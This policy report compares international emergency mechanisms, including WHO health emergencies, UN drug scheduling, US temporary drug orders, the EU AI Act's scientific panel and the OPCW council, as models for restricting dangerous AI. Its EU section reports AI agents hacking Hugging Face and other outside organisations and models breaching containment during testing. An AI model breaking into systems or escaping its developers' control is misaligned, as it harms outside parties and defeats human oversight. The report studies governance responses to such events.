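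An amendment binds every party that does not reject it within a set period, which was ten months for the 2024 amendments. Eleven parties rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of these said they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. The other four seem to have objected on political grounds, mainly sovereignty. It is unclear what a pandemic emergency declared by the director-general would mean for a state that has not accepted the category.

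The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, in a joint statement by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio (HHS, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations*, 2025). Viviana Munoz Tellez of the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, called the refusals misguided. She points out in *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2025) that the amendments give WHO no power to enforce anything and leave the director-general's recommendations non-binding. This answers the legal objection well, but it is a discouraging sign for AI, because a supporter of the system had to defend it by stressing how little it can compel.

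### The American departure and the charges of capture

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, after a year's notice. The government ended its funding, recalled its staff and stopped taking part in WHO committees, according to the US health department, HHS. It left owing WHO about $260 million (Bloomberg Government, *US Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million*, 2026). Lawrence Gostin, an expert on health treaties, argues that the president had no authority to withdraw alone, because the country joined through an act of Congress and needs another to leave (Fortune, 2026).

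One of Washington's stated reasons for leaving WHO was that member states had captured it. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) accuses WHO of mishandling the pandemic "that arose out of Wuhan, China" and of failing to show independence from the "inappropriate political influence" of its member states. Critics who make this charge usually say that WHO deferred to China in early 2020 when it should have pressed for more information.

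WHO's defenders can reply that the Regulations left it few alternatives. It cannot enter a country uninvited, and it depends for information on governments, which have reasons to withhold it. Berman and Sharma think that China probably hesitated to report Covid-19 for fear of economic damage, and note that South Africa suffered such damage after it detected the Omicron variant. A director-general who criticises a government may lose its cooperation in the middle of an outbreak. The statement of 17 May 2026 thanked the DRC and Uganda for their "frankness", and outsiders cannot easily tell whether such praise is deference or a way to keep information coming. These constraints explain WHO's caution but do not show that it was right. An AI agency that depended on a great power for access to its models would face the same suspicion of deference.

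Rubio made a milder version of the complaint in May 2026, saying that WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". Tedros answered that the criticism might come from a "lack of understanding" of the Regulations, since WHO supports governments' detection work and does not replace it. Tedros was willing to contradict the American secretary of state in public, though by then the United States had no membership or funding left to withdraw.

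American money had previously given Washington considerable leverage. HHS puts American payments at roughly $111 million a year in compulsory dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions. Washington could therefore withhold about five-sixths of the total without breaking any obligation. Völkerrechtsblog reports that WHO had to cut programmes, including some in the DRC and Uganda, because it lost its largest contributor, and that cuts to American aid also ended the jobs of thousands of community health workers who watched for outbreaks. Tedros said it would be difficult to attribute the late detection to funding alone.

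After the 2009 influenza pandemic, critics also objected that some of WHO's advisers had financial ties to manufacturers of flu drugs and vaccines, which stood to gain from the alarm. WHO denied that industry had swayed its decisions, and a later review by outside experts found no evidence that it had. AI developers, by contrast, would usually want advisers to play down a danger, though they might welcome an alarm about a rival's model. An AI agency would therefore need to disclose its advisers' interests, whether those interests favored raising an alarm or avoiding one.

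The 2026 declaration affected the DRC and Uganda, which both consented, so it did not test the director-general against a powerful opponent. With AI, the affected state would usually be the one where the developer trains its models, which for the largest models means the United States or China. China did not reject the 2024 amendments, but the United States proposed the reform, rejected the result under a different president and then left the WHO, all within about four years.

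### An advisory alert for AI

A director-general for AI with the WHO's powers could announce a danger within two days of a solid test result, but the developer could lawfully keep training. Such an alert would fail the test of speed. It could still help, because other governments could prepare their defences, and customers or cloud providers might choose to stop dealing with the developer.

Governments could also give the alert legal effect by writing it into their own law. Völkerrechtsblog cites research showing that governments relied on PHEIC declarations in emergency decrees during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that courts considered them when judging whether restrictions were lawful. The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, gives the director-general's declarations legal effects for its parties.

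An AI version might have each state pass a law in advance under which an international alert suspends the developer's licence for 30 days unless the national government cancels the suspension. The international official would still only advise, and each government would make the final decision, which meets much of the sovereignty objection. A government that wanted to protect its leading company would have to cancel the suspension openly and answer for it. It could also repeal the law, or never pass it, so this arrangement would restrain a government that is reluctant to impose restrictions much more than one determined to avoid them.

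An AI agreement that copied Article 12 would need to freeze the model's release during consultation, because a developer can publish a model's weights in far less than the forty-eight hours allowed for talks. The freeze would have to bind the developer, so even an otherwise advisory system would need this one limited binding power.

Reporting is harder to fix because a country that reports an outbreak risks travel bans. Khabook warns that the bans of 2026 may discourage governments from being open about the next outbreak. Similarly, an AI company that reported a dangerous capability could be the only one restricted, while rivals that reported nothing continued. Restricting every developer working on that capability would reduce the penalty for reporting, but it would also give all of them a reason to lobby against the alert.

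The lack of a lower alert level may matter more for AI than for disease. A laboratory can confirm a virus in a blood sample, but experts often disagree about what a test of a dangerous AI capability shows. AI tests written for known dangers will probably miss others, just as the Ebola test could not detect Bundibugyo. An early alert that required only further testing and the sharing of results would let an official act on weak evidence without declaring an emergency. It would require less of the great powers than any other trigger, but governments rejected an equivalent in 2024 even though it would not have been binding.

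## UN drug scheduling: scientists recommend, governments vote

WHO's director-general can declare a health emergency alone but cannot impose international controls on a drug alone. WHO assesses whether a substance is dangerous enough to control, and a commission of governments then votes on it. Unlike a health emergency declaration, the commission's decision is binding. Once it adds a drug to one of a treaty's lists, known as schedules, the treaty's parties must restrict who may make, sell and possess the drug.

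### Who may act

The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961) covers drugs with effects like those of cannabis, cocaine and opium. The United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) covers many drugs that appeared later, such as ecstasy. Under either treaty, any party or WHO can start the scheduling process by notifying the UN Secretary-General, who informs the other parties and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs.

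WHO then asks its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence to assess how likely people are to abuse the substance, how much harm it does and whether it has medical uses. The committee's members are independent specialists who "do not represent governments", according to CND Blog's *48th WHO ECDD Expert Committee on Drug Dependence* (2025). They hold an open session but agree on their recommendations in private. WHO's director-general endorses the recommendations before they go to the commission.

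The commission has 53 member states, elected by the UN's Economic and Social Council. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) sets out the voting rules in *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020). Under the 1961 convention, a recommendation passes with a simple majority of members present and voting. If all 53 vote, it needs 27 votes, but if 13 abstain, 21 are enough.

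Listing a substance under the 1971 convention requires 36 votes, two-thirds of the whole membership, so any 18 members can block a listing by opposing it, abstaining or staying away. Fourteen EU countries had votes in March 2026. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) would have them vote together, in which case they would need only four more members to block a listing.

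The two conventions also give governments different amounts of freedom to depart from WHO's advice. Under the 1961 convention, the commission can only accept or reject the change that WHO recommends. Under the 1971 convention, it must accept WHO's medical and scientific findings but may also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors. It can therefore refuse to control a drug that WHO considers dangerous, or control one against WHO's advice.

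A state that loses the vote has few options under the 1961 convention. It has 90 days to ask the Economic and Social Council to review a listing, which stays in force during the review. The 1971 convention allows 180 days and also lets a party give notice that "exceptional circumstances" prevent it from applying all the controls on a newly listed drug. If the drug is in the strictest schedule, the party must still license manufacturers, require prescriptions, control exports and imports, report statistics and punish violations.

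A partial opt-out of this kind might suit AI better than a full one. A government that refused to halt a training run could still be required to report it, so that other states would at least know about it, and to prevent the developer from publishing the model's weights.

### The power to act provisionally

The 1961 convention already allows provisional restrictions. Once a party or WHO has sent a notification about a new substance, the commission can order all parties to apply the controls of Schedule I, the convention's main list of dangerous drugs, until it makes an ordinary decision. The order is binding and does not require a finding from WHO first. The commission is made up of governments, and scientists have no formal part in the decision to issue a provisional order.

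The checks on this power are weak. The order has no expiry date and apparently lasts until the commission decides whether to list the drug. The Economic and Social Council can review decisions that amend the schedules, but a provisional order does not amend them, so the treaty, read literally, gives a dissenting state no appeal.

The 1971 convention gives the commission no equivalent power. If a notification suggests that a substance belongs in one of the two strictest schedules, each government must "examine" the possibility of provisional controls but decides for itself whether to impose them. A new drug could therefore face a binding worldwide order or none, depending on which treaty covers it.

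### One nitazene, from warning to control

Nitazenes are synthetic opioids that researchers at a Swiss company first made in the 1950s as possible painkillers. None became an approved medicine, but they have appeared on the illegal market since 2019. One of them, N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene, went through the ordinary UN procedure in 2025 and 2026.

CanTEST, a drug-checking service in Canberra, identified N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene in September 2024. In October, an American laboratory, the Center for Forensic Science Research and Education (CFSRE), found it in a blood sample from Ohio. CFSRE published its findings on 20 December in *N-Pyrrolidino Isotonitazene* (2024). The drug may have appeared earlier. UNODC's *World Health Organization recommends three NPS for scheduling* (2026) dates the first report to 2024, but UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters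 into force* (2026) dates it to 2023. The table counts from the December report.

| Date | Step | Days since report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | CFSRE publishes its report | 0 |
| 15 April 2025 | US drug agency notifies the health department | 116 |
| 26 June 2025 | US agency publishes a notice of intent | 188 |
| 15 October 2025 | US temporary order takes effect | 299 |
| 20–22 October 2025 | WHO's expert committee meets | 304–306 |
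| 27 November 2025 | WHO sends its recommendation | 342 |
| By 12 March 2026 | UN commission votes to list the drug | 447 at most |
| 29 May 2026 | UN control becomes binding | 525 |

The UN route took about 17 months from the laboratory report and 20 from the first identification in Canberra. The expert committee met for only three days of that time. Ten months passed before it met, and after WHO sent its recommendation, the vote had to wait for the commission's March session.

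Some of the waiting was useful. By December 2024, CFSRE had found the drug in only one person's blood, which is weak evidence for a worldwide ban. Governments also consulted before they voted. The European Commission proposed a common position on 18 December 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration asked for public comments in late February in *International Drug Scheduling* (2026).

The delay after the vote is harder to defend. A listing under the 1961 convention binds each party on the day that party receives the Secretary-General's letter, but the letter went out on 29 May, 11 weeks after the vote. Sending it promptly would have saved most of that time without changing anyone's powers.

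The commission could apparently have ordered provisional controls as early as 5 December 2025, when WHO reported on the expert committee's meeting at a commission session, according to the United Nations (2026). WHO had recommended the listing by then, but UNODC's notices mention no such order. Later that month, the European Commission reported that nine EU countries had detected the drug and two had linked it to at least three deaths. However, it could confirm that only two countries controlled it.

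At the same session in March 2026, the commission listed MDMB-FUBINACA, a synthetic drug that mimics cannabis, under the 1971 convention. UNODC had received the first report of it in 2015. This listing took effect on 25 November 2026, because listings under the 1971 convention take effect 180 days after the Secretary-General's letter. Slow procedure does not explain the whole 11-year gap, since detections increased sharply only in 2024. But an AI agreement that gave governments 180 days to comply would be of little use in an emergency.

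### Cannabis and coca

The nitazene had no recognised medical use, and governments had little reason to defend it. The reviews of cannabis and coca leaf, which had supporters, were slower and more political.

The 1961 convention placed cannabis in Schedule IV, a stricter category for drugs that are also in Schedule I. WHO launched a scientific review on 2 December 2016. *CND monitor* (2022) records that the commission voted on 2 December 2020 to remove cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV. Both stayed in Schedule I, so the parties still had to limit them to medical and scientific uses. Governments accepted this part of the experts' advice, but the fairly modest change took four years from the start of the review.

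A panel that can only recommend cannot control when governments act on its advice. The strict controls on cannabis remained in force while the vote was pending, so delay helped those who wanted to keep them. If provisional AI restrictions had an expiry date, as in the MIRI-linked drafts, delay would instead help a developer's allies. An AI agreement that relied on a panel's advice would therefore need a deadline for the council's vote.

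In June 2023, Bolivia asked WHO to reconsider the status of coca leaf, which people in the Andes have chewed and brewed for thousands of years. Colombia backed the request a year later. *The World Health Organization coca review* (Jelsma, 2026) reports that the leaf typically contains 0.2% to 0.8% cocaine and that chewing it has a mild effect comparable to coffee.

The expert committee met in October 2025, more than two years after the request. It acknowledged that chewing coca and drinking coca tea do not appear to pose significant public health risks. But it recommended keeping the leaf in Schedule I because turning it into cocaine is easy and profitable and the cocaine market is expanding (WHO, 2026). WHO adds that countries may still protect traditional uses in national law.

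Martin Jelsma, a researcher at the Transnational Institute, argues that the decision disregarded scientific evidence and the rights of Indigenous peoples. The committee had a legal basis for it, since the 1961 convention covers substances that are "convertible into a drug" as well as those that are harmful themselves. But the argument about the growing cocaine market is partly a prediction about crime and policing, and drug specialists have no special claim to make that judgement for governments.

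Bolivia could not take the question to a vote because the commission can change the schedules only as WHO recommends, and WHO had recommended no change. WHO writes that the commission "confirmed" the committee's conclusion, but the commission's members never voted on it. The committee can therefore prevent governments from removing a restriction, even though it cannot impose one itself. Bolivia and Colombia might well have lost a vote, but they would have had a chance to persuade other governments.

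An AI treaty could easily reproduce this problem by accident. If a council could lift a restriction only on a scientific panel's recommendation, the panel could veto ending it. The treaty could avoid this by letting the council lift a restriction against the panel's advice if it publishes its reasons.

Majority voting has at least kept the system working during wider disputes. *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), a report from the drug-policy network IDPC, notes that every resolution at the commission's 2026 session went to a vote, for the second year in a row. In 2025 only the United States called for votes on resolutions, but other countries have since begun to do so. The divided commission still listed three drugs, because listing a drug does not require consensus.

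### The US Attorney General's temporary orders

American law lets one official restrict a drug before scientists have finished evaluating it. The Attorney General can place a drug in Schedule I of the US drug law for two years if they find this necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General has delegated this power to the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which used it against N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene and six other nitazenes (DEA, *Schedules of Controlled Substances*, 2025).

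The official needs less evidence for a temporary order than for a permanent listing. Federal law lists eight factors for deciding whether to control a drug, but the official must consider only three for a temporary order: the history and current pattern of abuse, its scope and significance, and the risk to public health. The DEA can also skip the full scientific evaluation that a permanent listing normally requires, but temporary orders expire. The nitazene order runs until 15 October 2027, and the DEA can extend it by up to a year only if it has begun proceedings for permanent control.

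The DEA told the health department about the plan on 15 April 2025, and the department replied on 20 May that it had no objection. The DEA had to consider the reply, but the department could not have vetoed the order. On 26 June, the DEA published its intention and its evidence. The evidence for N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene included 12 laboratory reports from nine states.

A firmer limit is that the DEA cannot use this power against a drug that already has federal approval as a medicine or an exemption that allows researchers to test it. That makes sense for drugs, because patients may depend on them and another agency already oversees them, but the same rule could be dangerous for AI. If a regulator licensed a model and then discovered a new capability in it, the licence would protect the model from an emergency restriction.

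The American order took effect five days before WHO's experts met and more than seven months before the UN listing. It could legally have come sooner, because the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) gave 28 July, about a month after the notice, as the earliest date for the order, then took another 11 weeks. The DEA already had experience with these drugs, having temporarily controlled ten other nitazenes between August 2020 and July 2024. Giving power to one official removes the wait for a meeting but does not ensure prompt action.

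It also concentrates power in an agency whose main job is to fight drug crime. The DEA gathers much of the evidence, judges whether it is sufficient and issues the order, and no outside scientist has to agree. The expiry date limits the damage from a bad order, though two years would be a long time for an AI company unable to release its model.

A UN listing can help turn a temporary national restriction into a lasting one. The Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, has kept several other nitazenes in Schedule I to meet American obligations under the 1961 convention. This is some evidence that a great power will accept binding decisions by an international majority, but it is not strong, because the United States already wanted to control these drugs.

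### Molecules and capabilities

A state that proposes a new drug for control should supply its name and chemical formula so that laboratories can check whether a sample contains it. For example, CFSRE bought a reference sample of N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene from a chemical supplier and ran it through the same instrument as the blood specimen. The two took 6.84 and 6.73 minutes to pass through, and their chemical signatures matched. A laboratory in another country would probably get the same result if it repeated the test.

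The formula alone would not have identified the drug, because a related nitazene contains the same atoms in a different arrangement, but chemists can describe each arrangement exactly. Nobody can define an AI capability such as "the ability to break into computer networks unaided" that precisely, because a test's result depends on which networks the testers choose, which tools they give the model and how long they let it try.

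An AI agreement could instead restrict a named model, since a file of weights is as easy to identify as a molecule. But in drug control, a slightly altered variant can escape a restriction on a named substance. CFSRE's *N-Pyrrolidino Ethylene Isotonitazene* (2025) describes a variant of N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene with a longer link between two parts of the molecule. CFSRE found it in March 2025, seven months before WHO's committee considered N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene itself. UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control* (2026) reports 1,444 new psychoactive substances recorded so far, and the commission placed three under international control in March 2026. A developer could escape a restriction on a named model even more easily, by retraining it slightly and releasing it under another name.

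The drug treaties offer a partial solution. They list substances one by one, but the test for adding a new one is whether it could be abused in similar ways to drugs already on the list, with similar ill effects. A panel on AI could ask whether a new model performs at least as well as an already restricted one on an agreed set of tests. This would make later decisions quicker and more predictable, but it would not help when a model is the first to show a new danger, which is when a trigger matters most.

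Forensic laboratories can examine a drug that police have seized or a patient has taken, without the maker's cooperation, but an unreleased AI model exists only on its developer's computers. Unlike the makers of illegal nitazenes, the developer would also contest the panel's findings, with lawyers, customers and probably its own government behind it. Its case might therefore resemble those of coca or cannabis more than that of the nitazene.

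The 1971 convention's division of labour still seems worth copying. A panel's findings about what a model can do could bind the council, while governments would decide whether the danger justified the cost of a restriction. A government that wanted to protect its leading company could then argue that a halt was too expensive, but it could not base its vote on a different assessment of the model's capabilities.

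The American notice period, which gives drug sellers a month to clear their stock, is a poor fit for AI because it would give a developer time to publish a model's weights. An AI restriction would have to take effect before the developer's objections are heard, and expire in much less than two years.

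## Scientific panels on AI in the European Union and the United Nations

The European Union already gives scientists a formal role in restricting AI models. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lets a panel of independent experts send regulators a warning, called a "qualified alert", about a general-purpose model. Such models can do many different tasks, and they include the ones behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then decides how to respond and can go as far as having the model withdrawn from the European market. The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI, but it only assesses evidence.

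### From suspicion to alert

*Article 90*, in the European Commission's official online text of the Act, sets out two grounds for an alert. The panel needs "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets those conditions, and the Commission can designate others with equivalent capabilities or impact. An alert on the second ground can lead to extra duties for the developer, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The first ground matters more in an emergency. Suspicion is a low standard, and the panel could meet it before anyone had finished testing the model.

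The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of all the panel's members to adopt an alert, so 31 of the current 60 must agree, however many vote. But the panel's rules of procedure can include a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline. The regulation leaves open whether the panel could adopt an alert that way. If it could, absent members would in effect count for the alert rather than against it.

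Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time. The alert must include a contact at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. It goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

The office has two weeks to decide whether to act, starting when the alert is complete. If the office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the answer arrives, and the regulation does not limit how often the office can ask. Before acting, the office must inform the European AI Board, where the member states sit, but it does not need the board's approval. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation does not require it to give the panel reasons and provides no appeal.

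The panel may also struggle to get evidence. It cannot itself demand documents from a company. The member in charge of a task, the rapporteur, must first win the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then has another two weeks to decide whether the Commission should ask the company. Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may see what the company sends. If an alert relied on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 members voting for it would have to trust three colleagues' account of them. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative may have no appointed rapporteur, in which case apparently nobody could request documents.

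### What the Commission can do next

According to an explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, alerts will "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so it is not required to act.

The Commission can ask the company for documents and information under Article 91. It can also evaluate the model under Article 92, in particular after an alert about a concrete risk, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article. For an evaluation, the Commission can ask for access to the model and its source code, and can appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, to run the tests.

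The strongest power is the European Commission's, under *Article 93*. The Commission may "request" that a company comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Another explanatory passage, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, describes these requests as a way to enforce the law, although the word "request" sounds voluntary. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million.

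Under Article 93, the Commission could in principle restrict a model within days of an alert. It can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can restrict or withdraw a model whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission does not have to talk to the company first in either case. A company would probably challenge a restriction that no evaluation supported.

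The article sets no expiry date and requires no confirmation vote, so a restriction would last until the Commission lifted it, much like the open-ended pause in the MIRI-linked drafts. The panel can issue alerts, but only the Commission can impose a restriction.

It is less clear whether these powers cover a model that has not been released. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the market, and a company can train a model or use it internally without selling it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises the view of an analyst named Farrell, who argues that the Act already applies during pre-training, the first large stage of training, if the developer plans to offer the model in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, says the Act covers a model's whole life, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). A developer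 that planned to keep its best model for its own staff could argue that neither point applies to it.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that a later law, the AI Omnibus, postponed rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Omnibus did not delay the powers over general-purpose models, and the official text of Article 93, updated to 27 July 2026, shows no amendments.

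The Commission faced a real case almost as soon as its powers to enforce the EU AI Act took effect. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, days earlier, and that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Agents from Anthropic had also broken into outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

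The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mätzler describes the requests as less simple than their title implied, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked both companies to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026).

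That account, from 25 November, does not mention a qualified alert, and neither does the European Commission's description of the panel's work from earlier that month. An alert might not become public, because the regulation requires publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations but does not make clear whether an alert counts as either. An alert might also have added little, since the Commission was already questioning both companies and evidently does not need the panel's permission to do so.

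Everyone involved knew about the Hugging Face hack by the end of July, but almost four months later the Commission was still collecting answers. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urged EU leaders to use the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. The Commission may have had good reasons to wait, such as a lack of evidence that the companies' models still posed a danger. But the case does not support the idea that a strong legal power produces fast action.

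Testing can go faster when companies cooperate. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed advanced hacking abilities, the British government's AI Security Institute published detailed test results within six days, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Farrell notes that the British approach depends on companies' goodwill and suggests combining British technical skill with the EU's legal powers. A trigger holder needs both, because a panel with no testers would have to base its votes on the companies' own reports.

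### Who chooses the experts

The Commission chose the panel through an open call that ran from June to September 2025, and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, 22 months after the Act entered into force. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three members if enough suitable people apply, and these countries must supply at least four-fifths of the total. The panel includes two Americans and one Chinese national, although the United States and China have the most at stake. Virkkunen told Reuters that the most capable models come from those two countries.

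During their term, members of the EU panel cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any other interests, including relevant interests of close family members, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The rules do not bar former employees of AI companies, so someone could leave a developer one month and join the panel the next. Banning all former employees would prevent this, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how companies build and test AI models.

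The panel has much less protection from the Commission. The Commission appoints the members, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation, and can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, which checks for conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Members are paid only for tasks the AI Office requests, so they receive nothing for preparing an alert on their own initiative. These arrangements would matter mainly if the Commission did not want to hear a warning, for instance during a trade dispute with the United States.

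### The UN panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments. The panel's job is to assess evidence and give governments a common basis for discussion. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that the panel presented its first report around the time of the first Global Dialogue, which was held in Geneva in July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries.

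The UN panel cannot trigger restrictions, and it has no equivalent of the EU's alert that a regulator must answer. Nighat Dad, who has served on the panel, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI developers and their home governments can slow the technology down. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the panel's creation, expects no material change soon. Governments can review the panel's role only in 2027 or 2028. Oweke hopes they might then let it work on norms and principles, which would still fall far short of restricting a model. He calls persuading the American government to trust the UN "an extremely uphill task".

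Before the General Assembly acted, three political scientists proposed a design that would have given governments a larger role. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written for an Oxford research group, suggested a committee of 15 to 20 experts under a council of 40 states. The experts could not be current employees or well-paid consultants of governments or companies, though former employees could serve. The committee would write an annual report, which the council would approve by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote.

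The experts' wording would stand by default. If all 40 states voted, the council would need 27 votes to change a sentence, and a state that objected alone could only add a footnote. Approving the whole report would also take 27 votes, so 14 states could block approval. They could not keep its main findings secret, because the working groups that supplied the evidence would publish their own drafts first. Morse and colleagues argue that some political control makes governments more likely to use the results.

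The voting rule in the Oxford proposal is meant for reports, but a treaty could apply it to restrictions. A panel's restriction would then stand unless 27 of 40 states voted to lift it, so 14 states could keep it in force. This would give scientists far more power than the EU panel has. The proposed council would meet only three times a year, so the treaty would also need to provide for emergency meetings.

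### Should scientists be able to impose a restriction?

The best reason to let scientific panels trigger provisional restrictions is that the first decision in an emergency is mostly technical. Someone has to judge whether a test result means that a model can break into computer networks unaided, or whether the testers made it too easy. Ministers and diplomats would have to ask experts anyway. In the EU, a binding alert would save up to two weeks of processing, plus the time the Commission takes to decide on a measure.

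Scientists who serve in a personal capacity also have fewer competing interests than a government does. In November 2026 the Commission was seeking American support for a global AI pact, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. That might make it reluctant to restrict an American model, even if its own staff thought the danger was serious. An expert panel does not have a pact to negotiate, and 31 people are harder to pressure than one director-general.

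But a restriction requires a value judgment as well as a finding of fact. Halting a model may cost a company billions and take a useful tool away from its customers, and expertise in AI does not qualify anyone to decide whether the danger justifies that. Voters cannot remove a panel that gets the balance wrong. Governments do give binding powers to unelected experts, such as central bankers, but they usually set a narrow goal first. A goal like "keep inflation near 2%" is much easier to check than "prevent unacceptable risk from AI".

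Industry ties are also hard to eliminate. Morse and colleagues would keep people with current ties off the main committee but allow up to three in each working group, because companies know more than anyone else about what their models can do. This seems sensible for a report but would be harder to defend in a body whose vote could take a competitor's model off the market.

A binding vote might also change what the experts are willing to tell governments. An adviser who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of disaster can say so plainly, because somebody else will decide how to respond. If the same adviser's vote would shut down a product, the adviser would be strongly tempted to wait for better evidence, and companies would have much more reason to lobby, threaten legal action or attack the adviser's record. Governments can overrule the UN's drug experts under the 1971 convention, which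 frustrates the experts but relieves some of this pressure. If an alert became binding, the EU's standard for issuing one, "reason to suspect", would probably have to rise, and the panel would then warn later than it can now.

These objections are much weaker against a brief restriction. The EU could amend the Act so that an alert automatically stopped the company from releasing the model, or offering it to new customers, during the two weeks that the AI Office already has to respond. This kind of alert could require 40 of the panel's 60 votes, while an ordinary alert would still need only 31. The hold would lapse after two weeks unless the Commission confirmed it, so elected governments' appointees would still decide whether to impose a longer, more costly restriction. The hold would need a fixed end date, because otherwise the AI Office could prolong it by asking the panel for more information.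 It would also have to cover some internal use, because a ban on release would not stop an agent from escaping while its developer is still testing it.

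## Executive councils for chemical weapons and seabed mining

A council of governments has the political mandate that a scientific panel lacks, but it may meet too late, and its strongest members may protect themselves. Two existing bodies have voting rules and emergency powers that somewhat reduce these problems. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members. The International Seabed Authority, in Jamaica, regulates mining on the seabed beyond national waters.

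### Forty-one seats and no veto

The conference of the parties elects the OPCW's 41-member executive council for two-year terms. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives ten seats to Western and other states, nine each to Africa and Asia, seven to Latin America and the Caribbean, and five to Eastern Europe. The remaining seat rotates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. As a rule, 16 seats should go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions. An AI council could similarly reserve seats for the states with the most computing power.

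No member has a veto. A decision on substance needs two-thirds of the whole membership, or 28 votes, so 14 members can block one by voting no, abstaining or staying away. The 16 industrial states could together block a decision that threatened their companies, but they would need 12 more votes to pass a decision of their own. According to the OPCW, the council has generally worked by consensus.

Even a great power can lose its seat on the OPCW Executive Council. In November 2023, the parties elected Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania from Eastern Europe and left Russia out, as Interfax's *Russia loses seat on OPCW Executive Council following vote* reports. *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024), from the Washington think tank FDD, notes that this had never happened to Russia before. Russia lost its seat even though it probably has the largest chemical industry in its region, which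 "as a rule" qualifies a country for a seat. The MIRI book draft gives five great powers permanent seats on its AI council, and the United States and China would probably insist on at least a permanent seat each.

The OPCW council has little power to restrict anyone. If a state breaks the convention, the council can ask it to correct the violation by a deadline, inform the other parties and recommend action to the conference. If the case is grave and urgent, the council takes it to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Its procedures for inspections and for changing the lists of controlled chemicals are more useful models for an AI trigger.

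### Inspections that go ahead by default

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party that suspects a breach can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory. It sends the request to the council and the director-general at the same time. The director-general checks that the request is complete, begins preparations and tells the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to arrive. The council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

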